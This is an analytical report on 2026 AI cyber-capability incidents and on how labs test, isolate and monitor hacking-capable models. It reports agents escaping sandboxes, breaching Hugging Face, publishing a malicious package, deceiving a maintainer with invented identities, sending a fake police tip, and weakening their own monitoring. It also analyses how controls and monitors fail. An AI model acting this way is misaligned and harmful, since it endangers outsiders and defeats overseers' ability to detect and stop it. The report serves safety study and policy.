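The public record for open-source software is much worse. Anthropic publishes a running tally of its findings there, many of them unverified. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in early November, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

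People can't check the findings fast enough. By 22 May, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of the first 23,019 candidates and confirmed about 91 per cent of those reviewed, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). The firms had probably received the most promising candidates, so a smaller share of the rest may be real flaws. The model also rated eight of the 27 flaws with official identifiers as critical, but independent scoring confirmed only one of those ratings. Inflated ratings matter because overworked maintainers need to know which reports to read first.

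A fix can also help attackers before it helps users, because developers of open-source software often publish it in their code days or weeks before they ship the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this by giving GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped for its Firefox browser. The model built working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each, excluding the initial setup of the experiment. The researchers spent around $100,000 on similar attempts on Chrome, which failed. Finding more flaws earlier therefore helps most when developers can also ship the fixes quickly.

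These results weaken the case for urgency, because a better bug-finder would add to a backlog that maintainers already can't clear. Supporters can plausibly reply that the next model may be better at checking reports and writing patches, where maintainers need help, but the 2026 figures don't show this yet. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told Infosecurity Magazine that the tools and standards needed to resist AI-powered attacks already exist. His advice included taking unneeded services off the internet and fixing vulnerabilities within hours, which organisations can start doing without a new model.

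### What happened when attackers got a comparable model

GLM-5.3's release offers a rough test of how much the head start mattered. Anthropic had warned in April that the consequences of hacking abilities spreading could be severe. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) looks back on the first two and a half months after the release. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had claimed that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures, which people called "Black October", then followed, along with more reported hacks.

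Lambert mostly stood by his view that open models would speed up existing trouble without causing a new kind of disaster, but he said he was nervous about it and was not a cybersecurity expert. Both sides can cite this record. Public infrastructure had not collapsed, which counts against the most alarming predictions, but defenders had also been working with Mythos Preview for four months, and nobody can know what would have happened without it.

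### How far behind open models are

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, calls the time open models take to match closed ones a "preparation time" for defenders. AISI gave open models the same tests it had given older closed ones, matched each to the closed model with the most similar results, and compared their release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated corporate network, it matched a closed model nearly seven months older, though AISI considers this comparison weaker because it rests on fewer tests. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

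The newer estimates cover GLM-5.3 and fall in the same range. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) bases its estimate of the lag on an index that Epoch AI compiles from cyber benchmarks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated a lag of about four months. A direct comparison supports the lower figure. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. The two models came out about four months apart.

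On these estimates, an open model as good as Astra, which OpenAI released in September, would arrive between January and April 2027. That forecast is shaky. AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its measurements whether open models would repeat the latest jumps in ability. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios, while Astra completed nine of 10 in a similar but not identical set. The estimates also don't cover governments, which may have capable models they haven't released.

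### Two weeks, three months and a year

The harm from a delay depends on how much of the defenders' head start it uses up. If the head start is *G* and the delay is *D*, defenders have *G* − *D* left. This assumes that every leading closed lab stops at once, that defenders receive the next model *D* later, and that open developers keep to their schedule.

The last column of the table measures the harm of a delay in another way, by the number of patches it would postpone. It assumes that all such work would stop during the delay and that the next model would otherwise have produced patches at Glasswing's rate of roughly 360 a week (9,300 over about six months).

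| Delay | Head start left if the gap is 4 months | Head start left if the gap is 7 months | Patches postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | About 3.5 months | About 6.5 months | About 700 |
| Three months | 1 month | 4 months | About 4,700 |
| One year | None; open models arrive 8 months earlier | None; open models arrive 5 months earlier | About 18,600 |

The pauses of 2026 fall near the top of the table. OpenAI's two-week training pause in August and its 11-day stoppage in the autumn total 25 days, about a fifth of a four-month gap or an eighth of a seven-month one. Anthropic's pauses lasted several weeks. Z.ai, an open developer, also held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks of extra safety testing, so it lost as much time as OpenAI did in August.

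The table probably exaggerates the harm of short delays. Defenders can keep working with the models they already have, and if only one lab pauses, they can use a competitor's new model. Open developers may also learn from closed models, so a delay in closed models could slow them too. If a three-month delay slowed open developers by half as much, defenders would lose six weeks of their head start instead of three months.

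Short delays can add up, however. Six two-week pauses in a year set a lab back about as much as one three-month pause, unless it catches up in between. Losing that time may also matter more than it used to, since AISI sees no evidence that the growth in hacking ability will slow.

A year's delay, however, would let attackers download a model of a given strength months before defenders received a closed one, even with the longer gap. Defenders could download it too, and open models do help them. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that the model found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects. But defenders would get the model at the same time as attackers, with no time to repair anything first. A rule that could stop all the closed labs for a year needs a reason strong enough to justify losing that time.

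The start date of containment work matters more than its length. A lab that began a five-month project like Zero Energy only when its next model was ready would use up a four-month gap. But a lab can do the work while its previous model is still in use. The argument from urgency is therefore a good reason to build secure ranges early, but it gives labs very little reason to skip a two-week repair.

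### What an escaped test gives attackers

Moving quickly can also help attackers, because an agent that escapes its test environment may give them tools or access. Zhuo and colleagues want isolated ranges partly to prevent such leaks. In 2026, agents under test left private Hugging Face material, instructions for using accounts and a malicious package where outsiders could find them. Criminals could have used any of this, though the labs and AISI haven't reported that any did.

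One reply is that criminals with a capable open model don't need the malicious packages or exploits that a lab's agents leave behind. They can write their own packages, and software makers often learn of a zero-day soon after an agent uses it to escape, as happened with the flaw in OpenAI's package server.

That reply works for general hacking ability, which is spreading anyway, but not for particular secrets. An open model doesn't come with a valid password for Hugging Face's network, or with a working exploit for a flaw that only one frontier model has been able to find. An escaped agent could expose either one, and defenders would immediately lose their lead of several months on that system or flaw.

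## Whether a realistic test needs the live internet

A lab can prevent many of these leaks by testing models without internet access. But an attacker who uses the model will have internet access, so a closed test may understate what the model could do for them. A lab that trusts the low score may release the model with too few protections, and outsiders could be hurt after the launch instead of during the test.

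Live internet access is most useful for testing a model that falls slightly short of a danger threshold in a closed test. When a model fails offline, testers can't tell whether it lacked the skill or just a tool that any real attacker could download. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every attempt with the internet off, so a connection could hardly have made the verdict more worrying.

### What a closed test leaves out

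A human attacker who meets an unfamiliar system can download a program written for it, read the manual, or look up a flaw published that morning. An agent working offline has only what the testers installed and what it can write. For this reason, OpenAI let some of its sandboxes fetch software through a package server, and that server became the way out in July. Testers can copy packages into a closed environment beforehand, which solves much of the problem, but they have to guess what the agent will need. A wrong guess probably hurts weaker models more, since the models that solved Zero Energy could build or repair their own tools.

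Real targets are hard to copy in a test range. A range contains the weaknesses its builders thought of, plus a few they created by accident, while a real company has accumulated years of old accounts, forgotten machines and passwords that somebody left in public. A range would include something like the Hugging Face logins that OpenAI's agents found in a public dataset only if its designer thought to plant them. But a real company may also have staff watching its network, which can make it harder to attack than a range.

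Live services also change in response to what an agent does. Claude Mythos 5 had to get an email address and open an account before it could publish its malicious package on PyPI. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside networking providers during AISI's July test and tried to get round a service's limits on requests. A saved copy of a website can't reject a registration, and it has no abuse team to remove what the agent uploads.

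Finally, a closed test normally has nobody to deceive. In July, an agent invented identities to pressure a software maintainer. This was the first time AISI had seen a model use social engineering (manipulating people to get access or information) on real people. Testers can ask a colleague or another model to play the maintainer, but neither has a real maintainer's workload, habits or reasons for suspicion.

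### The case for controlled access

Dan Lahav is the chief executive of Irregular, whose misconfigured tests exposed models from three labs. In Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), he argues that measuring a model's capabilities means getting it "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". He and others think testers may have to put some models in realistic online settings, with controlled access that could extend to the live internet.

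Irregular sells this kind of testing, so Lahav has a financial interest in the answer. He could fairly reply that his firm's failures happened in environments everybody thought were closed, and that people who know a test is online will watch it more carefully. But AISI knew its connection was open and still had no monitoring designed for the test.

AISI allowed internet access in July to make the test realistic and to let its agents download tools, which it said was common among evaluators. It later argued that its job is to uncover this kind of behaviour before more capable models are widely deployed. That is probably the best argument for live access, because a closed range with no maintainer in it would have missed the deception. However, AISI hadn't set out to look for deception, and the people who encountered it hadn't agreed to help.

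Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, argued in Insurance Journal that models are already being tested on the internet, "intentionally or not, and the damage is done." That may be true for existing victims, but it doesn't justify creating more.

### The case against it

The July connection gave agents far more access than they needed. They could have downloaded tools through a connection that didn't let them open accounts, send messages or propose code to strangers. OpenAI reports that neither of GPT-5.6 Sol's two unsanctioned actions was necessary to complete the task. In one, the model tried to make a server holding attack code reachable from the public internet. The attempt failed, but AISI had needlessly exposed outsiders to that risk.

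Testing without the internet can understate a model's ability, but a live connection can inflate the score by letting the model look up answers. Solutions to public hacking puzzles circulate online, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for material to help them beat the scoring. A real bank has no answer key on the web, so an agent that finds a puzzle's solution online hasn't shown that it can break into a bank.

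Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a research scientist at the security company SentinelOne, told Insurance Journal that these models may have victims nobody knows about. If so, testers don't know how much harm there has been and can't properly weigh it against the benefit of realism.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI chose

Anthropic acted first, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set a default of no internet access for all cyber evaluations, both its own and those that partners run on unreleased models with reduced safeguards. The only outside connection allowed is to the interface through which the test software reaches the model, and testers must verify this before every evaluation.

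On 9 October Anthropic extended the cutoff to all its internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. It had found Claude models misusing real websites during work unrelated to hacking. Claude Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server after an analysis tool there returned an error. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on random web pages. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered it more than two months later. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins, but they show that the argument about exposure applies well beyond hacking tests.

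The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the limits will last until Anthropic establishes that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The company moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others, so it has given up some measurements. Its new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases when Anthropic tested them, but that is little evidence of how they would handle cases nobody has seen yet.

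On 23 October, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that its frontier models now train without live internet access. They use browsers and other applications on stored web content, in what the company calls an "offline world". According to the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, the model that escaped on 20 September did so from this offline world, so OpenAI had built it before the announcement. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports OpenAI's view that the live internet isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation".

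Stored pages are probably better for teaching a model to browse than for testing whether it can attack. OpenAI offers ChatGPT customers a similar offline search, and its help page suggests supplying the material or using live search when a particular address matters. The page also warns that results may not show exactly when OpenAI saved a page. Both limits would matter in an attack because the attacker needs current information about a specific target. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, citing TechCrunch, says it is unknown how well OpenAI's approach will work compared with letting models use the open internet.

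Complete separation would take more work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that research teams would essentially have to move into the data centres. He called this "a huge overhead" and doubted that the security benefits would justify it for a company acting alone. An OpenAI security engineer wrote on X that training runs need access to various resources, and that thousands of researchers constantly create and change the environments. OpenAI seems to have avoided some of this work by cutting off its models while keeping some connections for its own systems.

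### What remains connected

TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that some of OpenAI's monitoring and testing processes still require outside connections. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after July the company had kept connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Models aren't meant to browse through these connections, but OpenAI's own agents found flaws in the services, so a model might be able to escape its environment through them.

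OpenAI's restriction covers training and "most evaluation", so some tests could still go online. OpenAI also gives models broader access once employees start using them for practical work. The company plans to keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that it hasn't described those improvements.

Anthropic allows exceptions for cyber evaluations that need the internet. For these, it works with the outside evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its declared scope. The October cutoff doesn't cover everyday use. In one case Anthropic disclosed that month, Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee while a company researcher was using it for internal work. A ban on internet access during evaluations wouldn't have prevented that.

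### Between a closed network and an open one

Diario TI, drawing on an article by Ava Callegari for WebProNews, proposes testing in stages. Testers would start with simulated networks and copies of real services, then move to monitored environments with authorised targets and decoy data. They would use other outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a list of permitted destinations and human approval for any action that changes something.

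The drawbacks of each design depend on what the testers want to know. Suppose they want to know whether a model can complete a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker puts malicious code into software that other people install. The attacker has to write code that hides its purpose, get it accepted, and have it run on the victims' machines.

| Design | What it could reveal | What it could not reveal | Remaining risk to outsiders |
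|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network | Whether the model can plan the attack and write disguised code | Whether real reviewers and security checks would stop it | Low if the isolation holds |
| Copies of real services | Whether the code passes the same automated checks and runs on ordinary machines | Whether an experienced maintainer or the real service's staff would catch it | Low if the agent can't reach the originals |
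| Named targets that have consented | Whether a real project's reviewers would accept the code | Whether reviewers who had no warning would accept it, and how far it would spread | The project's users, if the code gets released |
| Human approval of each outside action | What the model would try against live services | Whether the attack would succeed, because the human should refuse the harmful steps | Anyone affected by an action that the human wrongly approves |

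The simplest simulations run no real software. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn reward, then placed it in scenarios based partly on the AISI and Hugging Face incidents. A second language model made up the result of every action. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies, while the publicly available models that Anthropic tested did not misbehave to the same degree. This is useful evidence about what a model will try to do, but it can't show whether an attack would work on real systems.

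A simulated network with working software can be used to test whether a model can carry out an attack. The model may realise that its surroundings are artificial, which is a serious problem for a test of how it normally behaves. This matters less in a capability evaluation, where testers want the model to try as hard as it can.

Copies of real services give a test realistic software and automated checks, but they protect outsiders only if the agent can't reach the originals. One of Anthropic's research models submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. If the network had blocked the real site, the test run would have failed instead.

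Testers need real people to find out whether an agent can fool them. A software project could agree to let an agent propose a malicious change at some point in the next six months, while its maintainers review proposals as usual. The warning would probably make them more careful, though less so over a long period. The project can't consent on behalf of its users, so testers would also have to stop an accepted change before its release. They would need technical limits on which systems the agent can reach, since written instructions may not be enough. OpenAI reports that AISI's instructions identified the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they weren't, but didn't explain how agents could use the internet.

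Human approval works with live services but takes a lot of time. If an agent makes 2,000 outside requests in a run and a person spends 30 seconds on each, one run needs nearly 17 hours of review. A set of 122 runs, like AISI's, would need about 2,000 hours. Reviewing only the requests that change something would cut the total to about 100 hours if they made up 5 per cent of requests. But an agent can split a harmful plan into requests that each look harmless, and a request that seems only to read a page can also send data out.

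For the supply-chain question, testers could probably learn most of what an open connection would show them by using copies of real services and a project that had consented to the test. They would miss approaches that nobody had thought to prepare for, such as an agent leaving offers of collaboration for other agents on a public website. That is a real loss, but once somebody has seen such an approach, testers can build it into a simulation, as Anthropic did with parts of the July incidents.

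### Testing the same models offline and online

Testers could settle the empirical part of the dispute by scoring the same models on matched offline and online versions of a test. AISI's July runs were all online and its Zero Energy runs were all offline, but the two sets used different ranges, so they don't provide this comparison.

A fair comparison would change only the agent's access to outside material and keep the range, instructions, scaffold and time limit the same. Testers could start with none, then add a local set of software packages, then stored web pages, and finally the live internet. If scores rose when testers added the packages and then stayed level, the agents had needed the software rather than a live connection.

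The comparison would need many attempts. Suppose a model solves a range 40 per cent of the time offline and 50 per cent of the time online. With 50 attempts at each version, the margin of error on that 10-point gap would be about 19 points, so the gap could easily be chance. About 400 attempts at each would usually be enough to detect a gap that size. If each attempt cost $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, all 800 would cost about $134,000, which a frontier lab can easily afford.

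The risk to outsiders is the bigger obstacle. At the 8 per cent rate AISI found in July, about 33 of 400 online attempts would include unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. At the rate for Mythos 5 alone, about 84 would. Testers could reduce this risk by letting agents read live pages and download tools through a tightly restricted service, and allowing other actions only against targets that had consented. That service would also need careful checking, because several Claude models got round limits Anthropic had placed on its web tools.

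This restricted version would measure the value of current information and downloaded tools, but not of unrestricted contact with people and services. If it raised scores very little, the case for live access would depend mainly on that contact, which testers can study with consenting targets. If it raised scores a lot, labs that test offline could compensate by lowering their danger thresholds instead of putting every later test online. They would have to repeat the comparison as models improve, because a model that can build its own tools may gain less from downloading them.

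## Whether isolation and monitoring can hold a model that is good at hacking

Requiring labs to secure their test environments before training or testing models for hacking makes sense only if labs can secure them. Testing a model offline protects outsiders only if the model stays offline, and on 20 September one of OpenAI's models went online.

Jensen Huang expects ordinary engineering to solve containment, which would let a lab secure its test environments before it starts training and testing models for hacking. Zvi Mowshowitz expects models to improve faster than the infrastructure that contains them. If he is right, the fixes made after one model will not be enough to contain a stronger one.

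### Why independence matters more than the number of layers

OpenAI wrote in November that the July intrusion showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. It now relies on defence in depth. How much this helps depends on whether the layers tend to fail together.

Suppose a test environment has three layers and each fails in one run out of 100. These numbers are invented. Suppose also that the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one layer doesn't make the others any more likely to fail. The chance that all three fail in the same run is

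(1/100)³ = 1/1,000,000

In 141,000 runs, about as many as Anthropic examined in its first review, the lab would expect 0.14 escapes and have roughly a 13 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

Now add a shared cause, such as a stolen administrator password that lets an agent switch off every layer at once, and suppose it occurs in one run out of 10,000. That alone would produce about 14 escapes over the same 141,000 runs. If *s* is the chance of the shared cause, *p* is the chance that any one layer fails by itself and *n* is the number of layers, the chance of an escape is approximately

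*s* + *pⁿ*

Extra layers shrink only the second term, which is already tiny.

| Environment (invented numbers) | Expected escapes in 141,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers, no shared cause | 0.14 |
| Three layers, with a shared cause once in 10,000 runs | 14.2 |
| Five layers, with the same shared cause | 14.1 |
| Three layers, with a shared cause once in 100,000 runs | 1.6 |

Adding two more layers makes almost no difference, whereas making the shared cause of failure ten times rarer prevents about nine in ten escapes. A lab with a limited budget should usually look for whatever could defeat all its layers at once before it builds another.

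A model's hacking ability can also make the layers fail together. Suppose 99 runs out of 100 use a weak model that never gets past any layer, and the remaining run uses a strong model that always gets past all three. Each layer still fails in one run out of 100. A lab that measured the layers separately and multiplied the results would again calculate one escape in a million runs. The true rate would be one in 100, or 1,410 escapes in 141,000 runs.

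An escape also requires the model to try. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of runs in one set of adversarial Anthropic tests, where it couldn't complete the task without escaping. If only 1.5 per cent of the runs in the example included an attempt, and the shared cause mattered only in those runs, the expected number of escapes would fall from 14 to about 0.2. Better-behaved models would help a great deal, but a lab can't safely assume such a low rate in a hacking test, where it has reduced the model's refusals and told it to attack something.

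### Which failures of 2026 had a shared cause

In the July intrusion at OpenAI, agents used a single package server to get software, reach the internet and pass messages to each other, so a weakness in that server undermined several controls together. OpenAI has since built network controls intended to ensure that one compromised service doesn't by itself open a route to the internet or to other internal networks.

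The message board also meant the runs were no longer independent, because any agent on it could use what another had discovered. The arithmetic above treats each run as a separate chance of failure. When agents share discoveries, one escape can lead to hundreds, so the expected number of separate escapes may badly understate the harm.

The failures at Irregular also had a shared cause, the mistaken belief that the test machines were offline. Nobody checked this, so the network stayed open. The belief probably made close monitoring seem less necessary too. Anthropic then told its models in their instructions that the machines were offline, and the models used this as a reason to continue. Because several labs used Irregular, the problem affected more than one company.

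AISI's failure in July fits this pattern less well. The institute had left internet access open on purpose, so there was no network barrier to fail. Its runs were linked, though, because later agents used accounts that an earlier agent had set up.

The September escape is harder to classify. The network filtering had a gap, and OpenAI had configured a second detector for this kind of unusual traffic to exclude the environment where the run took place. The automatic stop then failed. Zinner doesn't report a single cause for these failures. But if each of the three controls failed independently and only once in 100 runs, all three would fail together only once in a million runs. It is much more likely that some of them were far less reliable than that, or that they shared a weakness. Perhaps nobody had tested the whole sequence, from escape to shutdown, in that environment.

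### What attacking a sandbox proves

A lab can look for weaknesses in its sandboxes by having models attack them. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a benchmark called SandboxEscapeBench and found that frontier models could break out of a common type of sandbox when it contained known weaknesses. In October, OpenAI reported that it had attacked its own defences and found serious flaws in several layers, but no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden the agents' activity.

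A successful attack shows that a flaw existed and that the search was good enough to find it. A failed attack is much harder to interpret. SandboxEscapeBench is an unusually clear example because the researchers deliberately put a flaw in each of its 18 tasks. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reported that models had not solved the hardest tasks under the conditions tested. Someone who saw only those results might have thought the sandboxes in those tasks were secure.

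Within about two months, Claude Mythos Preview had solved every task at least once. It had a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original limit, so the improvement may have come partly from the larger budget. Marchand and colleagues warn that finding no successes at one budget doesn't rule out a vulnerability. While they were developing the benchmark, models also found four ways out that they had not intended. They were specialists building an environment to study escapes, so an ordinary research team would probably leave mistakes too.

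The benchmark doesn't show that a model can escape from a well-maintained sandbox, because the sandbox weaknesses were planted and nobody was monitoring the agents. Mythos Preview's 14 failed attempts are also mildly reassuring. In all of them the sandbox stopped responding, which would probably attract attention in a monitored system. At OpenAI, a crash finally made staff look again at the package server in early July.

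If *n* independent attempts to escape all fail, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true escape rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a model would escape less than once in 141,000 runs, a lab would need about 423,000 attempts without an escape. The result would apply only to that model, making the same amount of effort in the same environment, so the lab would have to repeat the tests for a stronger model.

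According to Diario TI, OpenAI gave its attacking agents code and configuration details that an escaping model might not have. The agents found fewer vulnerabilities as the campaign went on, which may mean that few remained, or only that these agents could not find the rest.

Comparing two separate searches can help estimate how many flaws remain in a test environment. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. A standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. The teams have found 23 between them, so about two remain. If only three flaws appear on both lists, the estimate rises to 100. The teams have then found 32, so about 68 remain. The method assumes that the teams search independently. Two teams of agents running on the same model may find the same easy flaws and miss the same difficult ones, which would make the estimate too low.

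The test environment also keeps changing, and any change can create a new weakness. A lab that has found every flaw could have a new one within days, even if its models haven't improved.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as a goal the company is working towards. It acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. Engineers can estimate how often an aircraft part will crack from how often similar parts have cracked before, but past success in containing AI models is a less reliable guide because a new model may be better at hacking than earlier ones.

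The evidence so far favours Mowshowitz on software barriers. A lab can have good reason to trust one version of an environment with the models it has already tested there, but it loses that reason when the environment or the model changes. Huang's side can reply that the lab's tools for finding flaws improve along with its models, though the tools remain a generation behind the model it trains next.

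### The case for an air gap and its costs

Two software barriers can share a weakness because the same skill defeats both. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose guidance Marchand and colleagues cite, recommends virtual machine isolation as a bare minimum, with further restrictions inside the virtual machine. OpenAI's agents have also broken out of virtual machines, in July and again during the company's own tests.

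Greater capability should help a model much less against an air gap than against another software filter, because an air gap leaves it no connection to attack. Staff can also check an air gap by inspecting cables, radios and other equipment, without having to predict what the next model will discover.

Staff still have to cross an air gap to bring in new software and take out results. A model could put harmful code in its output, and somebody might later run that code on a connected machine. An air gap around a data centre also doesn't separate the agents inside it. Diario TI describes an OpenAI experiment in which models in separate virtual machines exchanged secrets through the hardware they shared. Agents that could do only that wouldn't endanger outsiders, but they might compromise the lab's own systems and test results.

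Steven Adler objected that research teams would have to move into the data centres, and he doubted this was worthwhile for a company acting alone. An OpenAI security engineer complained in September that nearly all their posts on X drew five to ten comments about sandbox security or simply disconnecting the models. The engineer thought these comments reflected a gap between what the public understood and what labs faced in practice, but still considered the problem tractable.

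Adler is probably right that an air gap would be a burden for training. A large run depends on many tools and on people who keep changing the tasks, and some of those people would have to move or travel constantly. His point about acting alone explains why a company might not choose an air gap, but it is a weaker argument against air gaps in general. Hugging Face would have benefited from better isolation at OpenAI regardless of what other labs did.

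Isolation should also cost much less for a safeguards-off evaluation than for training. A test can use a fixed set of software and a small staff, and it may finish within days. Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. A lab could keep one disconnected site for its most dangerous tests without moving its whole research operation there.

An air gap would be harder to arrange for outside evaluators, because many use a model through a connection to the developer's servers. The lab would have to install the model at the evaluator's site or invite the evaluators to its own. Labs may be reluctant to hand over copies of unreleased models, which would be valuable to thieves.

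OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now, partly because an air gap can also make monitoring harder, according to TechCentral.ie. But OpenAI's agents found flaws in almost every service that kept an outside connection, so the equipment that helps staff watch a model may also give the model a way out. A one-way link could carry records out of an isolated site, but staff couldn't send a stop command back through it, so they would need somebody on site or a separate switch.

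### How quickly staff have to stop an escape

If isolation fails, monitoring can still prevent harm, provided that staff act before the model reaches anything important. They have enough time when

*a* + *d* + *k* < *h*

where *a* is the time from escape to alert, *d* is the time people take to decide, *k* is the time it takes to stop the model, and *h* is the time from escape to harm.

After July, OpenAI set a limit on *d*. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Pausing when in doubt is a sensible default. In June, staff who only partly understood an alert let the run continue.

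The September escape came 25 days after OpenAI published this rule. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, which led "to confusion around whether it should have been stopped," according to OpenAI's report, quoted by Zinner. Somebody ended the run by hand after two and a half hours, roughly five times the limit if the alert belonged to the most severe class.

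The delay caused no reported harm, and most of the chatbot replies quoted in the report were unhelpful. Zinner notes that OpenAI's public summary of its safety case left out what should happen after monitoring detected a breach, though the full document may have covered shutdown.

Whether two and a half hours is too slow depends on *h*. During the July intrusion, the agents took more than a day to get from their first escape to Hugging Face's systems, so even a slow shutdown could have prevented that breach. But the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, so stopping the model after two and a half hours would have been too late. It also wouldn't have removed the package, which was already on somebody else's server.

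### Why a replay is weaker evidence than a live test

*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) describes OpenAI's enlarged monitoring system. OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded activity from July. Business Today reports that the replay produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes OpenAI's belief that this "would have given our responders time to interrupt the activity". Even with a delay like September's after the alert, responders would have had more than 27 hours before the breach.

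The replay is useful because a monitor that missed the July activity would plainly be inadequate. But during its investigation, OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at recognising the kinds of behaviour involved. A good result on the same incident is therefore much weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle a new one.

Recorded agents also can't respond to being watched, whereas a live model might notice the monitoring and hide its intentions or move faster. The replay could measure when an alert would have gone out, but not whether staff would have understood it and stopped the run. A replay of the September escape would have reproduced the quick alert but missed the most important fault, the failed shutdown. Diario TI points out that the July replay was OpenAI's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent validation of it.

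The September incident is better evidence because it happened live, but it is only one case. Catching one escape out of one is statistically consistent with a monitor that catches as few as one in 20. The sample is also biased, because an escape that no monitor or person noticed wouldn't be on record.

### How reliable the monitoring has been

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if escape attempts are rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab does a million runs and 100 of them involve an escape attempt. A monitor that catches 99 per cent of the attempts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other runs would produce 99 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one alert in 100 would be real. Staff would hesitate to stop an expensive training run because of such an alert. If the monitor wrongly flagged only one run in 10,000, about half the alerts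 would be real.

OpenAI hasn't published detection rates, but it acknowledges that false alarms limit what it can do. Only alerts from frontier training can page staff at any hour. Alerts from other work page staff during working hours, and OpenAI has turned paging off for internal use of its coding tool, Codex. Staff might therefore not review an escape from a cyber evaluation on a Friday night until Monday, even if the monitor flagged it within minutes. Some critical alerts can already pause a run automatically, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. In late October OpenAI was still working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

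The timing of checks matters too. NDTV Profit reports that for frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex use, OpenAI checks an agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. The company is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. Until then, a long uninterrupted turn can go unchecked for more than 30 minutes.

The outside review by METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of Codex. Because of these gaps, about 10 per cent of the traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The reviewers tested the system as it stood on 21 July, before the main improvements, so the figure may be out of date. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the vulnerabilities and is still working on one. METR originally reported that OpenAI had fixed them all, then corrected its notice on 29 October.

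Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, describes more recent cases in which two agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring during routine engineering work. Neither run stopped automatically. Bad judgement is another possible shared cause of failure, because if agents help maintain the systems that monitor them, the same bad judgement can both create a danger and disable the monitoring meant to catch it. OpenAI has told its automated reviewer to block such changes, but says it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation for the behaviour.

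Monitoring may also get harder as models improve. Much of it depends on reading a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI says that advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what that reasoning reveals. OpenAI's earlier research also found that penalising a model when its reasoning exposes misconduct can teach it to hide the misconduct. The company therefore doesn't change a model's reward when a monitor flags a training attempt, and it keeps the attempt in training. That seems wise, but it means that a separate grader has to teach the model to behave better, because the monitor's alerts don't do so directly.

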